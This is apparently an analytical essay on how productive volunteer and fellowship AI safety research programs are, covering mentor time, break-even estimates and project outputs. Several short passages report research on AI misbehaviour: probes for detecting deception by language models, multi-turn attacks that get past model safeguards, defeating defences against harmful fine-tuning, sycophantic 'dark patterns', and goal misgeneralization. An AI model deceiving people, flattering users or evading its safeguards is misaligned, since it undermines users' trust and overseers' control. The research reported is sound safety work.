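Google Summer of Code may not have caused the difference, because it selects its participants and many of them would probably have done well anyway. Ouf and Guizani also matched people by how many commits they made, so we can't tell from the comparison whether a program led people to contribute more.

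The comparison of how long people stayed also has a problem. Event participants stayed a median of 8.2 months, and people who joined on their own stayed a median of 4.8 months. But the second group included only people with no activity during the events, which take place in summer, October and December. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly everyone who stayed active for a whole year, making people who joined on their own look less committed than they are.

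The program's effect is clearest while it is running. In their first 12 weeks, 69% of mentored newcomers worked steadily, compared with 19% of those who joined on their own. Deadlines, mentors and stipends are all likely reasons. Many people left afterwards. The median mentored newcomer stayed for 5.9 months in total, about three months beyond the usual length of the program.

An alignment program could reasonably hope for the same steady work over three months, though perhaps less of it without a stipend. Matching the high rate of accepted work is harder, because a Google Summer of Code participant joins a project that already has code, tests, users and a maintainer who wants the new feature, while many alignment teams start with a question and have to find an audience for the answer. Teams that add to a tool researchers already use, as the volunteers on Inspect Evals did, are in a much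 better position.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI is the best example of volunteers doing machine-learning research that others went on to use. It began in July 2020, when a few people on the chat service Discord set out to make an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. By the end of that year, it had released the Pile, a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text for training language models. It released GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022.

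EleutherAI's direct output was valuable. Companies and universities trained models on the Pile and built on EleutherAI's models, and its evaluation software became a common way to compare language models. In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training so that researchers can study how a model changes as it learns. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have used Pythia heavily.

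But EleutherAI had several advantages over a three-month team, the most important of which was probably continuity. Seven of the Pile's twelve authors also co-wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, more than a year later. They could reuse the data, the code and what they had learned from earlier mistakes, and they could delay a release until it was ready. If the group had broken up after three months, it would not even have finished the Pile.

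It also had far more computing power than a volunteer team can normally afford. Google provided the chips for GPT-J through a program for researchers, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided them for GPT-NeoX-20B. SPAR's grants of up to $30,000 would pay for many useful experiments on existing models, but not for training models like these, which were among the largest openly available at the time.

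EleutherAI became a nonprofit with full-time staff in early 2023, so Pythia isn't purely the work of volunteers. The earlier models are better evidence of what volunteers can do, but these volunteers weren't typical. Several were already skilled programmers or researchers, and a small group stayed with the project for years. Many other online groups must have tried to build something similar and produced nothing notable.

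A short program could still help start a group like this. The organisers would need to notice which teams wanted to continue and help them find computing power and money, as Apart Research tries to do with its fellowship. EleutherAI's success shows that unpaid people can produce important research tools, but it is little evidence of what they can finish by a short program's closing event in April.

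### When AI writes the code

Coding agents could reduce the problem that Brooks described. If one person with an agent can write as much code as four people without one, the project no longer needs the six lines of communication among those four. But someone still has to check the code, and there is now much more of it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

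He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using the tools, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased a developer's output by 46%. After adoption, output rose by an average of 44% in newer repositories and 12% in those started before 2022, though the 12% could be due to chance. This is encouraging for alignment teams, which often write their code from scratch.

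The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. On these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

People also reviewed less carefully. The share of pull requests that received a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled most of the extra work by approving more pull requests without comment. This suggests the company's reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading.

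Lighter review did not cause an obvious fall in quality. Developers were no more likely to undo a change after it was merged, and they didn't follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. But these measures would miss a fault that nobody had noticed yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years. They are even less reassuring for research, because if an experiment measures the wrong thing, the code can still run perfectly and nobody will have a reason to undo it.

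The company could ask its employees to review more code, but open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some have responded to the extra work by limiting what people can send them. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, announced that the project would stop paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Too many people had been sending worthless reports, many written by AI, and volunteers had to investigate each one. Inspect Evals goes further by keeping a list of approved contributors.

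SPAR and AI Safety Camp choose their participants in advance, so strangers can't send them unlimited work. But their own teams can still produce more than mentors have time to review, though on a smaller scale. A team that once produced two experiments a week can now produce ten, while its mentor has the same few hours to read them. A sensible response is for the team to show the mentor only the two most important experiments.

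## Mentor time as the limiting input

An experienced researcher who spends an afternoon with a volunteer team can't spend it on their own research. Volunteers are easier to find than mentors. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, according to Kairos (2026), and expected to accept well over 500 people. How much good research the participants produce depends partly on what their mentors do for them, and on how much of that work could be done by people who are easier to recruit.

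### Choosing the question

Newcomers often can't tell whether a question will take three months or three years, or whether anyone needs the answer. Mentors usually have a better idea. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a cohort of 63 scholars. Most of the mentors helped to shape their scholars' projects, and some assigned a topic or offered a list of topics.

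A written plan can do part of this, because writing one makes people say what they will do and how the result could reduce the risk from AI. AI Safety Camp requires one from every project lead. But someone still has to judge the plan, which seems to be hard. Reviewers at MATS graded fellows' research plans in three successive cohorts, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares the grades with later outcomes. The correlation between a plan's grade and the mentor's rating of the fellow fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and then 0.06 over the three cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation with the number of papers a fellow later published was never above 0.04.

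These fellows had all passed a strict selection and had a mentor, so probably few of their plans were hopeless. Plans from less experienced leads must vary more in quality, and a reviewer could catch some of the bad ones even if review can't rank the reasonable ones.

A team can also pick a question that somebody has already shown to be answerable. SPAR has listed replications of published safety papers as examples of suitable projects. A replication is less exciting than a new idea, but the team knows the experiment is feasible and can compare its result with the original.

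### Noticing that a project is stuck

A team can spend weeks on an approach that a mentor would have recognised as a dead end. If four people each work ten hours a week, a warning that prevents two weeks of wasted work saves 80 hours.

The mentor can give that warning only if they know what the team is doing. Rocket and colleagues note that scholars sometimes hide problems from their mentors, whose opinion helps decide whether a scholar can stay in the program and may also reach funders.

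MATS responded by hiring *research managers*, who follow the progress of several projects without directing the research. In the autumn 2023 pilot, a staff member met weekly with each scholar mentored by Ethan Perez. The manager asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power it needed, and whether the scholar had any feedback for Perez, then sent him a summary. Perez said the notes gave him "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins.

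MATS offered research management more widely that winter and asked mentors and scholars what it had been worth. The median mentor reported gaining four productive hours over the ten weeks, and the median scholar reported gaining ten. Mentors typically valued the service at $3,000 and scholars at $1,000. These are rough estimates by people who had liked the service, but even if they are accurate, four hours is small compared with the 60 hours a mentor spends over the same period when talking to three scholars for two hours a week each.

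Most of the benefit probably came from help that scholars would not otherwise have had. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors whether they would have put in the extra time themselves, 57% said "probably not".

A research manager can see that a team has made no progress for three weeks, but deciding whether to abandon the approach takes knowledge of the subject. Of the mentors who had a manager, 40% suggested that managers could use more research experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, argues that a great research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher. That seems right for keeping projects moving, but less so for judging their direction.

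Kairos now plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support its newer or less experienced mentors. At an hour and a half per team a week, one manager working 40 hours can cover 26 teams, as many as AI Safety Camp had in its whole 2024 edition.

Written reports take even less mentor time, but they can come late in a project. In spring 2025, SPAR required a midterm and a final report. By the midterm, a team has used about half its hours.

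### Checking results and vouching for people

Checking takes time that many mentors don't have. On an older page for mentors, SPAR asks them to meet the whole team every week and each mentee individually every week or two. With four mentees, a one-hour team meeting each week and a half-hour meeting with each mentee every fortnight take two hours a week. That is the minimum SPAR allows, so a mentor who gives only that much has no time left to read code or drafts. MATS estimates that many of its mentors have only an hour or two a week to discuss the technical side of the research.

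A research manager could insist that a team repeat its experiments, and the team can record in advance which results would count against its idea, but neither step can establish whether the experiments measured the right thing. Proposals to replace mentoring, such as by paying bounties to outsiders who answer a research question, have the same problem. One MATS mentor replied to such a proposal that checking the answers would take many hours, and that spending those hours on mentoring would probably produce more research.

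A mentor can also vouch for people afterwards. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person or getting a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A first-time AI Safety Camp lead can't supply a trusted reference, however well they know the team. A research manager from a respected program might be able to, at least on whether someone is reliable and communicates well.

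References don't improve the research itself, but they matter for recruitment. The interviewees suggested a standard form on which mentors would rate each fellow's research taste (their judgement about what is worth pursuing), speed, communication and independence. The form might be less informative than it sounds, because MATS (2026) found in its own data that mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to do so on all of them, and that a single overall factor explained 60–70% of the variation.

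### When a team repays its mentor

A mentor who gives 4 hours a week for 13 weeks spends 52 hours on a team. Four volunteers who each work 10 hours a week put in 520 hours over the same period. If the mentor would otherwise have spent those 52 hours on research, the project produces a net gain in research only if an average volunteer hour is worth more than a tenth of a mentor hour.

That is a lenient test, because the 520 hours include learning and meetings. On the assumptions used earlier, the team has only about 264 hours left for research, so each of those has to be worth about a fifth of a mentor hour. Over the range that SPAR allows, the break-even point varies a great deal:

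| Mentor hours per week | Mentor hours in total | Break-even value of any team hour | Break-even value of a research hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 5% of a mentor hour | 10% |
| 4 | 52 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 78 | 15% | 30% |
| 10 | 130 | 25% | 49% |

These figures leave out the time mentors spend choosing their teams. For the SPAR project that drew 249 applicants, spending three minutes on each would have taken more than 12 hours.

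The table leaves out the effect of supervision on the team's output, so it doesn't show that mentors should do as little as possible. If a volunteer hour is worth a tenth of a mentor hour, a warning that saves 80 volunteer hours is worth eight mentor hours. A mentor who cuts back from four hours a week to two saves 26 hours, but could easily lose more than that by failing to warn the team about a few dead ends.

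Mentoring looks less worthwhile if the mentor could have done the whole project alone. Suppose it would have taken them 40 hours. Over 13 weeks, supervising for two hours a week takes 26 hours, so the mentor saves 14. At four hours a week the mentor loses 12 hours, and at ten hours a week they lose 90. Coding agents make such losses more common.

Mentors get much more research time from full-time fellows for each hour they put in. According to Rocket and colleagues, the median MATS scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Over ten weeks that is 20 hours, against about 400 from the scholar, so the break-even point is 5%. After the same 30 hours of learning and two hours of meetings a week as before, the scholar has about 350 hours left for research, and each has to be worth only 6% of a mentor hour, compared with 20% for the volunteer team with a four-hour mentor. The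 comparison somewhat favors MATS, because the two hours don't include time the mentor spent reading drafts alone. Still, part-time programs seem to save money on stipends partly by using more mentor time for each hour of research.

The calculation assumes mentoring displaces research, and for MATS mentors it mostly did. In the same survey, 74% said mentoring had taken time from their existing projects, and 95% said taking on another scholar would have slowed their own projects. A few would have mentored for another program instead, in which case the field lost less research.

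SPAR says that its mentors expand their research output and learn to manage research, and that many invite mentees back for another project or hire them, but it gives no figures. The MATS survey comes closest to testing these claims. Far fewer mentors said the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to, which Rocket and colleagues attribute to first-time mentors hoping for too much from ten weeks. SPAR's program is slightly longer, but its mentees work far fewer hours a week, so its mentors should probably expect less.

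MATS mentors nonetheless rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 8.2 out of 10 on average. One said an interpretability benchmark was being built that otherwise wouldn't have been. Another thought the research had mattered less than the practice at mentoring, and planned to take two or three interns that summer instead of one or two. If that experience is typical, a project that fails the break-even test can still be worthwhile because it adds to the supply of mentors. The effect should be strongest for people who have never supervised anyone, and SPAR presents itself to junior mentors as a chance to try leading research.

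### Are mentors really scarce?

The main evidence for a shortage is a set of 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted in the last quarter of 2025 and wrote up in a report. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders that MATS chose based on its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical work. Teichman presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so we can't use it to estimate how widespread any of the problems are.

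The interviewees said that each senior person can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations with money to hire therefore turned away promising juniors and looked for people who could work independently from the start. Some of the larger organisations had room for more juniors but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Organisations also found that three-month fellowships are often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

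MATS's own experience suggests that mentor time is not the limiting input. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors wanted a total of 223 scholars, but MATS had places for only 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor.

Some of these applicants may not have been good enough. MATS had 12 advisers rate them out of 10, generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, and took some between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. But it set those cut-offs partly to fit the number of places, so it probably rejected some capable mentors for lack of room. A year earlier, Rocket and colleagues reported that MATS had lacked the funding to give mentors as many scholars as they wanted.

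I think both accounts can be true. An employer who hires a junior researcher needs somebody to supervise them for years, while a fellowship needs a mentor for a few hours a week for three months. Many people who could not take on the longer commitment might enjoy the shorter one. Short programs are therefore limited less by how many people are willing to mentor than by how many have good enough judgement to do it well.

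Other organisations see a different shortage. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, argued in April 2026 that the hardest people to find were generalists, such as program managers, founders and research managers. They had talked to about 30 senior leaders, and reported that research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants while other jobs often get between zero and five. They were also launching a residency for generalists, and MATS runs a program that supplies research mentorship, so each side described a shortage that its own program could help with. Both sides describe a shortage of research managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also calls them particularly hard to find, although it relies partly on the MATS interviews. If research managers are that scarce, programs that want them to take work off mentors may have to train them first.

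Interviewees also said that senior engineers got much more out of coding agents than junior ones did, which bears on how AI tools change the value of a volunteer's time. Experienced engineers noticed when the generated code was badly designed and told the agent how to fix it, while juniors often accepted whatever it produced, and someone later had to rewrite it. These were impressions from a year ago, and agents have improved a lot since, so the complaint about messy code may be out of date. But the 2026 studies of AI agents doing research suggest that someone still needs to judge what an agent has done.

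If agents speed up mentors more than volunteers, fewer teams will break even. Suppose a volunteer hour used to be worth 15% of a mentor hour, above the 10% that a team with a four-hour mentor needs to break even. If agents double what the volunteer gets done in an hour and quadruple what the mentor does, the volunteer hour falls to 7.5% of a mentor hour, and the same project now produces less than the mentor could have produced alone in the hours spent mentoring. However, agents can also answer many of the questions about code and background reading that newcomers used to take to their mentors, which should reduce the mentor hours a team needs.

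### Selective mentoring or open leadership

Programs have responded to the shortage of mentor time in two main ways. MATS and similar fellowships reserve well-regarded mentors for the strongest applicants. AI Safety Camp lets people with much less experience than those mentors lead projects.

The case for selection assumes that a few researchers will do most of the good. If so, an hour spent mentoring one of them is worth far more than an hour spent on an average applicant. Rocket and colleagues say that MATS would therefore rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Its mentors set demanding tests. For example, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show how far they got. He then took 30 people into a month of remote training and kept ten for the main program.

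This works only if the program can tell who the best people are, and MATS's data suggest that applications are a poor guide. In three cohorts, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A programming test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. These figures understate how useful selection is, because MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected, many of whom would presumably have done worse. But luck plays a large part in which strong candidates get a place. With about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 offers in summer 2026, MATS must have turned away many people who would have done just as well.

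In the 2024 discussion, AI Safety Camp organiser Linda Linsefors praised MATS but said it couldn't scale, because it draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known researchers. She argued that MATS leaves out dozens of people who could mentor and hundreds worth mentoring. AI Safety Camp instead uses an open call to find project leads "you've never heard of" who will give their time in exchange for extra help. Linsefors thinks these leads largely make up for their inexperience by sharing in the work.

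The break-even calculation supports part of this. Suppose an AI Safety Camp lead works ten hours a week and spends four of them managing four volunteers, who work 40 hours between them. To break even, the volunteers' time again has to be worth a tenth as much per hour as the lead's, but the lead is perhaps a year or two ahead of them instead of ten. Nearly any competent volunteer should manage that. Most of the camp's leads would not otherwise be mentoring for MATS, so a critic in the same discussion was wrong to worry that the camp might use mentors' time inefficiently.

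The more serious doubt is about the questions such leads choose. The critic pointed out that people in alignment have often struggled to pick useful directions without experiments to guide them, and many of the camp's projects have been conceptual. A funder who looked at the leads for one edition was unexcited by nearly all of their ideas. But a former participant whose own camp had used established mentors glanced at the 2024 projects and was surprised to find them no worse on average, though neither opinion is evidence of how the projects turned out.

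Linsefors responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that the solution to alignment may well be something nobody has thought of yet, so people should follow their own ideas without much curation. I think this is a good reason to accept unfashionable projects, and MATS similarly admits lower-rated mentors for variety. It is a weaker reason to accept a project whose central idea somebody has already tried and abandoned. An inexperienced lead may not know about the earlier attempt.

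An experienced researcher could often spot that from the plan. AI Safety Camp listed 27 projects for 2026, and reading and commenting on all their plans would take 54 hours at two hours each.

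## What the alignment programs have produced

AI Safety Camp ran its tenth edition from January to April 2025 and later listed what the teams had made. The list covers 27 of the 32 projects that had taken applications. The other five may have merged, ended early or never reported back, so the list probably makes the edition look slightly more successful than it was.

### One edition, project by project

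The table sorts each project by its most finished public result. Some could reasonably go in a different row.

| Most finished result | Projects |
|---|---|
| Paper | 4 |
| Research post or written report | 6 |
| Software, data or prototype | 4 |
| Talk, slides or poster only | 6 |
| Course | 1 |
| Advocacy or policy campaign | 3 |
| Website or collection of links, hard to classify | 3 |

Unfinished work appears in most of the rows. At least seven teams described their results as early, preliminary or inconclusive.

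Two of the four papers report experiments. One team tested whether language models update their stated probabilities in line with Bayes' theorem when given new evidence, and found that larger models do this more consistently. Another found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, relies heavily on punctuation marks in several layers, while a DeepSeek model does so in only one and Google's Gemma in none. Because the three models differ so much, it isn't clear what the finding implies for safety. The third paper surveys other people's research.

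The fourth, on trust between agents, is mainly the work of Abram Demski, an established researcher. He gave a talk most weeks and met each of his four students individually. They helped him revise a paper on his own approach, and two of them became co-authors. The students probably learned a lot, but Demski might have finished the paper sooner alone.

AI Safety Camp says that several of the edition's projects became published papers. In its list, it names a conference for only one of the four papers, the punctuation paper, which the team had submitted to AAAI, a large AI conference. The list came out in September 2025, probably before AAAI had decided whether to accept the paper.

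Some of the most interesting work isn't in the papers. A team of four spent about six weeks testing whether linear probes can detect deception by a language model. The probes did about as well as another model asked to judge the text. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reached a similar result at the same time. The field would therefore have learned this without the team's work, but the result is more believable because two teams found it.

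Another team returned to soft optimisation, the subject of Jeremy Gillen's 2023 project. Gillen's team had written mostly about theory, but this one built practical versions of the quantilizer and compared them with the usual method, which penalises an AI system for straying too far from a reference behaviour. The quantilizers did better in both tests. This could be useful, but the only output listed is a short talk, which isn't enough for other researchers to check or extend the experiment.

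The clearest sign of outside demand is that the official code of the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, now includes a template written by a team that tried to automate safety research. The template is for experiments with steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity.

Later work can change the results listed here. Diogo Cruz's team reported that attacks spread over several messages are better than single messages at getting past a model's safeguards. Later in 2025, most of the team published a paper that found that much of this advantage came from having more attempts, and that repeating single-message attacks worked about as well.

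Having more people didn't obviously help. The largest team, with 23 members, ended with an intermediate report on how models process numerical data, while the four-member punctuation team finished a paper. This fits the evidence from open-source software, though two projects are too few to show that small teams are better.

### Goal misgeneralization

AI Safety Camp's best-known result comes from its fifth edition, in 2021, when a team studied AI agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* lists the team as Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, with Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator.

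One of their experiments used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right, though it could still get past the obstacles. "Get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward during training, so training hadn't favoured the intended goal over the other.

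Alignment researchers had worried about this kind of failure for years, mostly in theory. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave what they called the first explicit demonstration. The three team members wrote the paper with Langosco and Lee Sharkey, which confirms its link to the camp.

The first version of the paper appeared on 28 May 2021, a month before the camp published its account of the teams' work, so the team must have done the main experiments during the camp or very soon after. The version that most people cite, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. By then the team had renamed the problem, David Krueger had joined as an author, and Le was no longer listed. The authors last revised the paper in January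 2023.

Other researchers used the result. Rohin Shah of DeepMind highlighted it in his Alignment Newsletter. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published their own paper on goal misgeneralization with further examples, including a language model. The term is now standard in the field.

This is strong evidence that a volunteer team can produce important research. It is weaker evidence that beginners can do so alone, because the first author of the conference version was an outside collaborator. The team also had an unusually good question. The theory already existed, the experiment required few resources, and anyone who watched the agent run past the coin could see that it had failed.

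### Results that took longer

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but if the model's weights are public, someone else can easily undo this by training it on a few harmful examples. Domenic Rosati's team, from the 2024 edition, worked on this problem. The team first set out what a good defence would have to achieve, then tested one meant to scramble the model's information about harmful subjects, so that further training has less to recover.

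NeurIPS, another leading conference, accepted the second paper later that year. Other researchers then tested the defence and found that an attacker could defeat it with fairly small changes to how they trained the model. This is disappointing for the method, but the researchers thought it was worth testing, and most camp projects get less attention than that.

The team's first paper appeared in February 2024, weeks after the camp began, so much of the thinking probably came earlier. The second appeared in May, after the camp ended. Several established academics were among the authors. The camp contributed people and perhaps momentum, but crediting both papers to three months of volunteer work would be wrong.

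The longest delay was for a project from the first camp, in 2018. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied how learning agents behave when the outcome depends on what others predict they will do. NeurIPS accepted their paper in 2021, so a count of the first camp's papers after a year would not have included it.

AI Standards Lab's work on European standards has also taken years, and its value is harder to establish. The lab grew out of a 2023 team that drafted text for standards under the EU AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers, so a few good sentences in a standard could affect many companies.

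The lab was still involved two years later. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) says that Koen Holtman, the lab's standards expert, helped update an overview of the process in June 2025. The European Commission expected the European standards bodies to publish the first harmonised AI standards in 2026. It would then review them and decide whether to give them legal effect.

Someone could test Ariel Gil's belief that the camp made the standards much stronger by comparing the lab's proposals with the final text and asking other committee members which changes they would have made anyway. Most of the credit for any improvement would still belong to the years of work after the camp.

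SPAR mentors can continue a project in another round with new mentees. For spring 2026, SPAR listed a project by Diogo Cruz and Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri to build a test of how well AI agents understand their own situation. In an earlier project, the mentors and other mentees had started to define this kind of understanding and improve on a test from Google DeepMind. A further round gives a difficult project more than three months, but the mentors have to teach each new group the background. A fair count of SPAR's results would treat both rounds as one project and include both groups' hours.

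### From hackathon reports to papers

Apart Research's most prominent result is DarkBench, a test for "dark patterns" in chatbots. The term originally described website designs that manipulate people, for example by making a subscription hard to cancel. DarkBench uses 660 prompts to check for six kinds of behaviour, such as flattering users, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging people to keep chatting.

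ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the paper for a talk in 2025, along with roughly 210 others from more than 11,000 submissions. That is about 1.8% of submissions, not 1.8% of accepted papers, as Apart Research describes it. According to Apart, the paper also led the EU's AI Office to ask Esben Kran, then Apart's chief executive, for technical help with testing models for manipulation.

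Kran co-wrote DarkBench, so it is partly the work of Apart's staff. The paper shows that Apart can produce good research with people from its programs, but it isn't evidence of what beginners can do in a weekend.

In November 2025, Apart Research reported these totals:

- more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons
- 485 research reports from those hackathons
- 105 fellows
- 22 peer-reviewed publications by the fellows

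The 22 publications equal 4.5% of the 485 hackathon reports, but this is only a rough guide to the share of reports that become papers. The publications are by Apart's fellows, and a fellow's paper may have little to do with their original report. The fellowship predates the current intermediate stage, the Studio, which Apart added in late 2024. Some teams may also have published without Apart's help, which would make the true rate higher.

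Reports from the summer of 2025 could hardly have become peer-reviewed papers by November, because a selected team spends four to six weeks in the Studio, then four to six months in the fellowship, and then waits for reviewers. Apart also chooses which teams continue and has limited places, so the rate partly reflects its budget.

The fellowship produced about one publication for every five fellows. Apart puts the cost of supporting a fellow at around $5,000. At that rate, 105 fellows would have cost $525,000, or about $24,000 per publication, not counting the hackathons and the Studio. That seems reasonable only if the paper is good.

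Counts of reports are also becoming less informative. Apart's more recent totals are 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects. If Apart counted the same way both times, there was one report for every ten participants up to November 2025 and one for every three since then. Coding agents are a likely reason, because they make it much easier to finish a project in a weekend, so the number of reports per person can rise without people learning proportionally more about alignment.

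### Two hubs in 2026

In June 2026, Apart ran a hackathon that drew 216 submissions and had 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The Bogotá hub's 33 participants, most of them new to AI safety research, produced 11 projects. Two of these won prizes, two more received honourable mentions, and six ranked in the top 20% worldwide.

AI Safety México reported that 65 people attended the Mexican hubs, mainly in Mérida and Guadalajara, and submitted 19 projects. None of the participants had published or done AI safety research before, and many arrived expecting to build a product. One project ranked in the top 20% and four in the top half. Apart selected one project for its fellowship.

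The rankings don't support AI Safety México's conclusion that prior experience mattered less than the organisers expected. If the Mexican projects had been typical of the hackathon, about four would have been in the top 20% and nine or ten in the top half.

Bogotá's success is also weaker evidence than it appears. Apart reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America, so the prizes weren't a direct comparison with every other region. With 17 hubs, at least one was likely to do very well by luck. Seven of the 30 projects from Bogotá and Mexico were in the top 20%, which is about average.

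The hubs spent little per report, about $310 in Bogotá and $120 in Mexico, not counting the organisers' unpaid time or what Apart spent on prizes and judging. But the judges' scores only rank the 216 projects against each other, so they can't rule out that even the best is of no use to an alignment researcher.

### The criticism of January 2024

The most detailed public argument about a program's research followed *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024), an appeal for money. The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa replied that he saw an over 30% chance that funders had a good reason to say no.

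Kwa found that all but two of the papers on the camp's fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the newer two was in what he called a second-tier journal, and the other was at a NeurIPS workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference. He counted 52 participants in the previous edition and thought that they and the participants in the edition before it had had enough time to publish. He also suspected that MATS and other newer programs were now attracting the best applicants.

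A former participant who posted as Laplace, and had given the camp €5,000, pointed out that the page listed only eight papers. Six papers from 2018 to 2021 is 1.5 a year, so one would expect three in the next two years. If papers arrive at random at that rate, two or fewer would appear about 42% of the time. Kwa's figures are therefore better evidence that the camp had never produced many papers than that it had got worse, for which they are almost no evidence.

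Kwa's count also left out some work. Only a month earlier, a team from the 2023 camp had posted a paper on how small models solve mazes. Rosati's project was just beginning, and within a year it led to a main-conference paper of the kind Kwa had looked for. But it was one of 26 projects in that edition, which had 159 participants by the final count in AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

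Remmelt Ellen, the other organiser, replied that the camp had never tried to get papers into selective venues, and that much of the most important alignment research first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. He pointed to about 50 results from earlier camps, many of them blog posts. He accepted papers as a "sanity check" and said he would worry if later camps produced fewer papers, grants and jobs for their size. Linsefors put more weight on what participants learned.

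Kwa answered that peer review at least checks that work is new, clear and of a minimum quality. He has a point, especially for experimental work. Ellen is right that a good blog post can matter more than a conference paper, but most don't, so a long list of posts doesn't show that the teams produced valuable work.

Oliver Habryka criticized the camp's plans after assessing it for the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on AI risk. Almost none of the research directions or project leads excited him, and he thought the leads were much worse than in earlier years, when the fund had supported the camp and he had been happy with the result. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but decided there were too few and recommended against a grant.

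Habryka believed he had looked at the 2023 edition. Its public results were mostly blog posts and the maze paper, so his low expectations seem fair if one cares only about research. But the 2024 edition, which also relied on its project leads, produced Rosati's papers. A funder who rejected the whole program because most of its leads looked weak would also have rejected Rosati's team.

Laplace, who was unimpressed by the competence of the field's funders, argued that a lack of funding was poor evidence against the camp. Another commenter, who had made a different decision about the camp, agreed, adding that there were few funders and drawing only weak conclusions from whether a project was funded.

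### Why Anthropic's fellows publish more

Over 65% of fellows in Anthropic's fellowship have published, a high rate compared with the volunteer programs. Some of their work has had practical uses. According to Anthropic, one fellow developed a way to block whole classes of attacks on a model's safeguards after seeing only a few examples, and the company made this a key part of the protections on its models. Other fellows released software for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

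Time explains part of the gap. A fellow who works 40 hours a week for four months has about 680 hours. If 30 of those hours go to learning and two hours a week go to meetings, roughly 620 are left for research. On the same assumptions, a volunteer who works ten hours a week for 13 weeks has 74. The stipend makes the fellow's schedule possible, because few people can do eight times as much research without being paid.

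Each fellow also gets about $60,000 for computing over the program, roughly 60 times what AI Safety Camp hopes to find for a whole team. Fellows choose from projects proposed by Anthropic's researchers, so someone experienced has already judged the question worth asking. Selection also matters, because many of those admitted would have published something wherever they worked. The program tells fellows to aim for a public result such as a paper, while AI Safety Camp leaves this to its teams.

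No one can say how much each of these contributes, because they occur together. A program could test this by paying a randomly chosen half of its teams, or by giving some teams, also chosen at random, a larger computing budget.

The 65% figure also depends on what counts as publishing. Anthropic counts people instead of papers, and its examples include software and work on its own blog. By the same generous method, 108 of the 174 team places (62%) on AI Safety Camp's 2025 list were on teams that released a paper, research post, written report, software or data. If only papers count, the figure is 21 places (12%).

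A volunteer program can look almost as productive as Anthropic's fellowship or far less so, depending on how the publication rate is defined. The fellowship's work is very probably better on average, but the publication rates don't show this.

### Counting papers when a few matter most

Kwa's objection to counting new researchers, that a few of them do most of the good, applies to counting papers too. If one program produces 20 papers that nobody uses, and another produces three, one of which changes how AI companies test their models, the first looks about seven times as productive by paper count.

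Heavy-tailed value also makes it hard to judge a program by a single edition. If one project in 100 is worth 100 points and every other project is worth one, the average project is worth about two points, and about half of that comes from the rare successes. An edition with 27 projects would have only a 24% chance of including one. About three editions in four would therefore look mediocre, and judging the program by any of them would underestimate its average value by about half.

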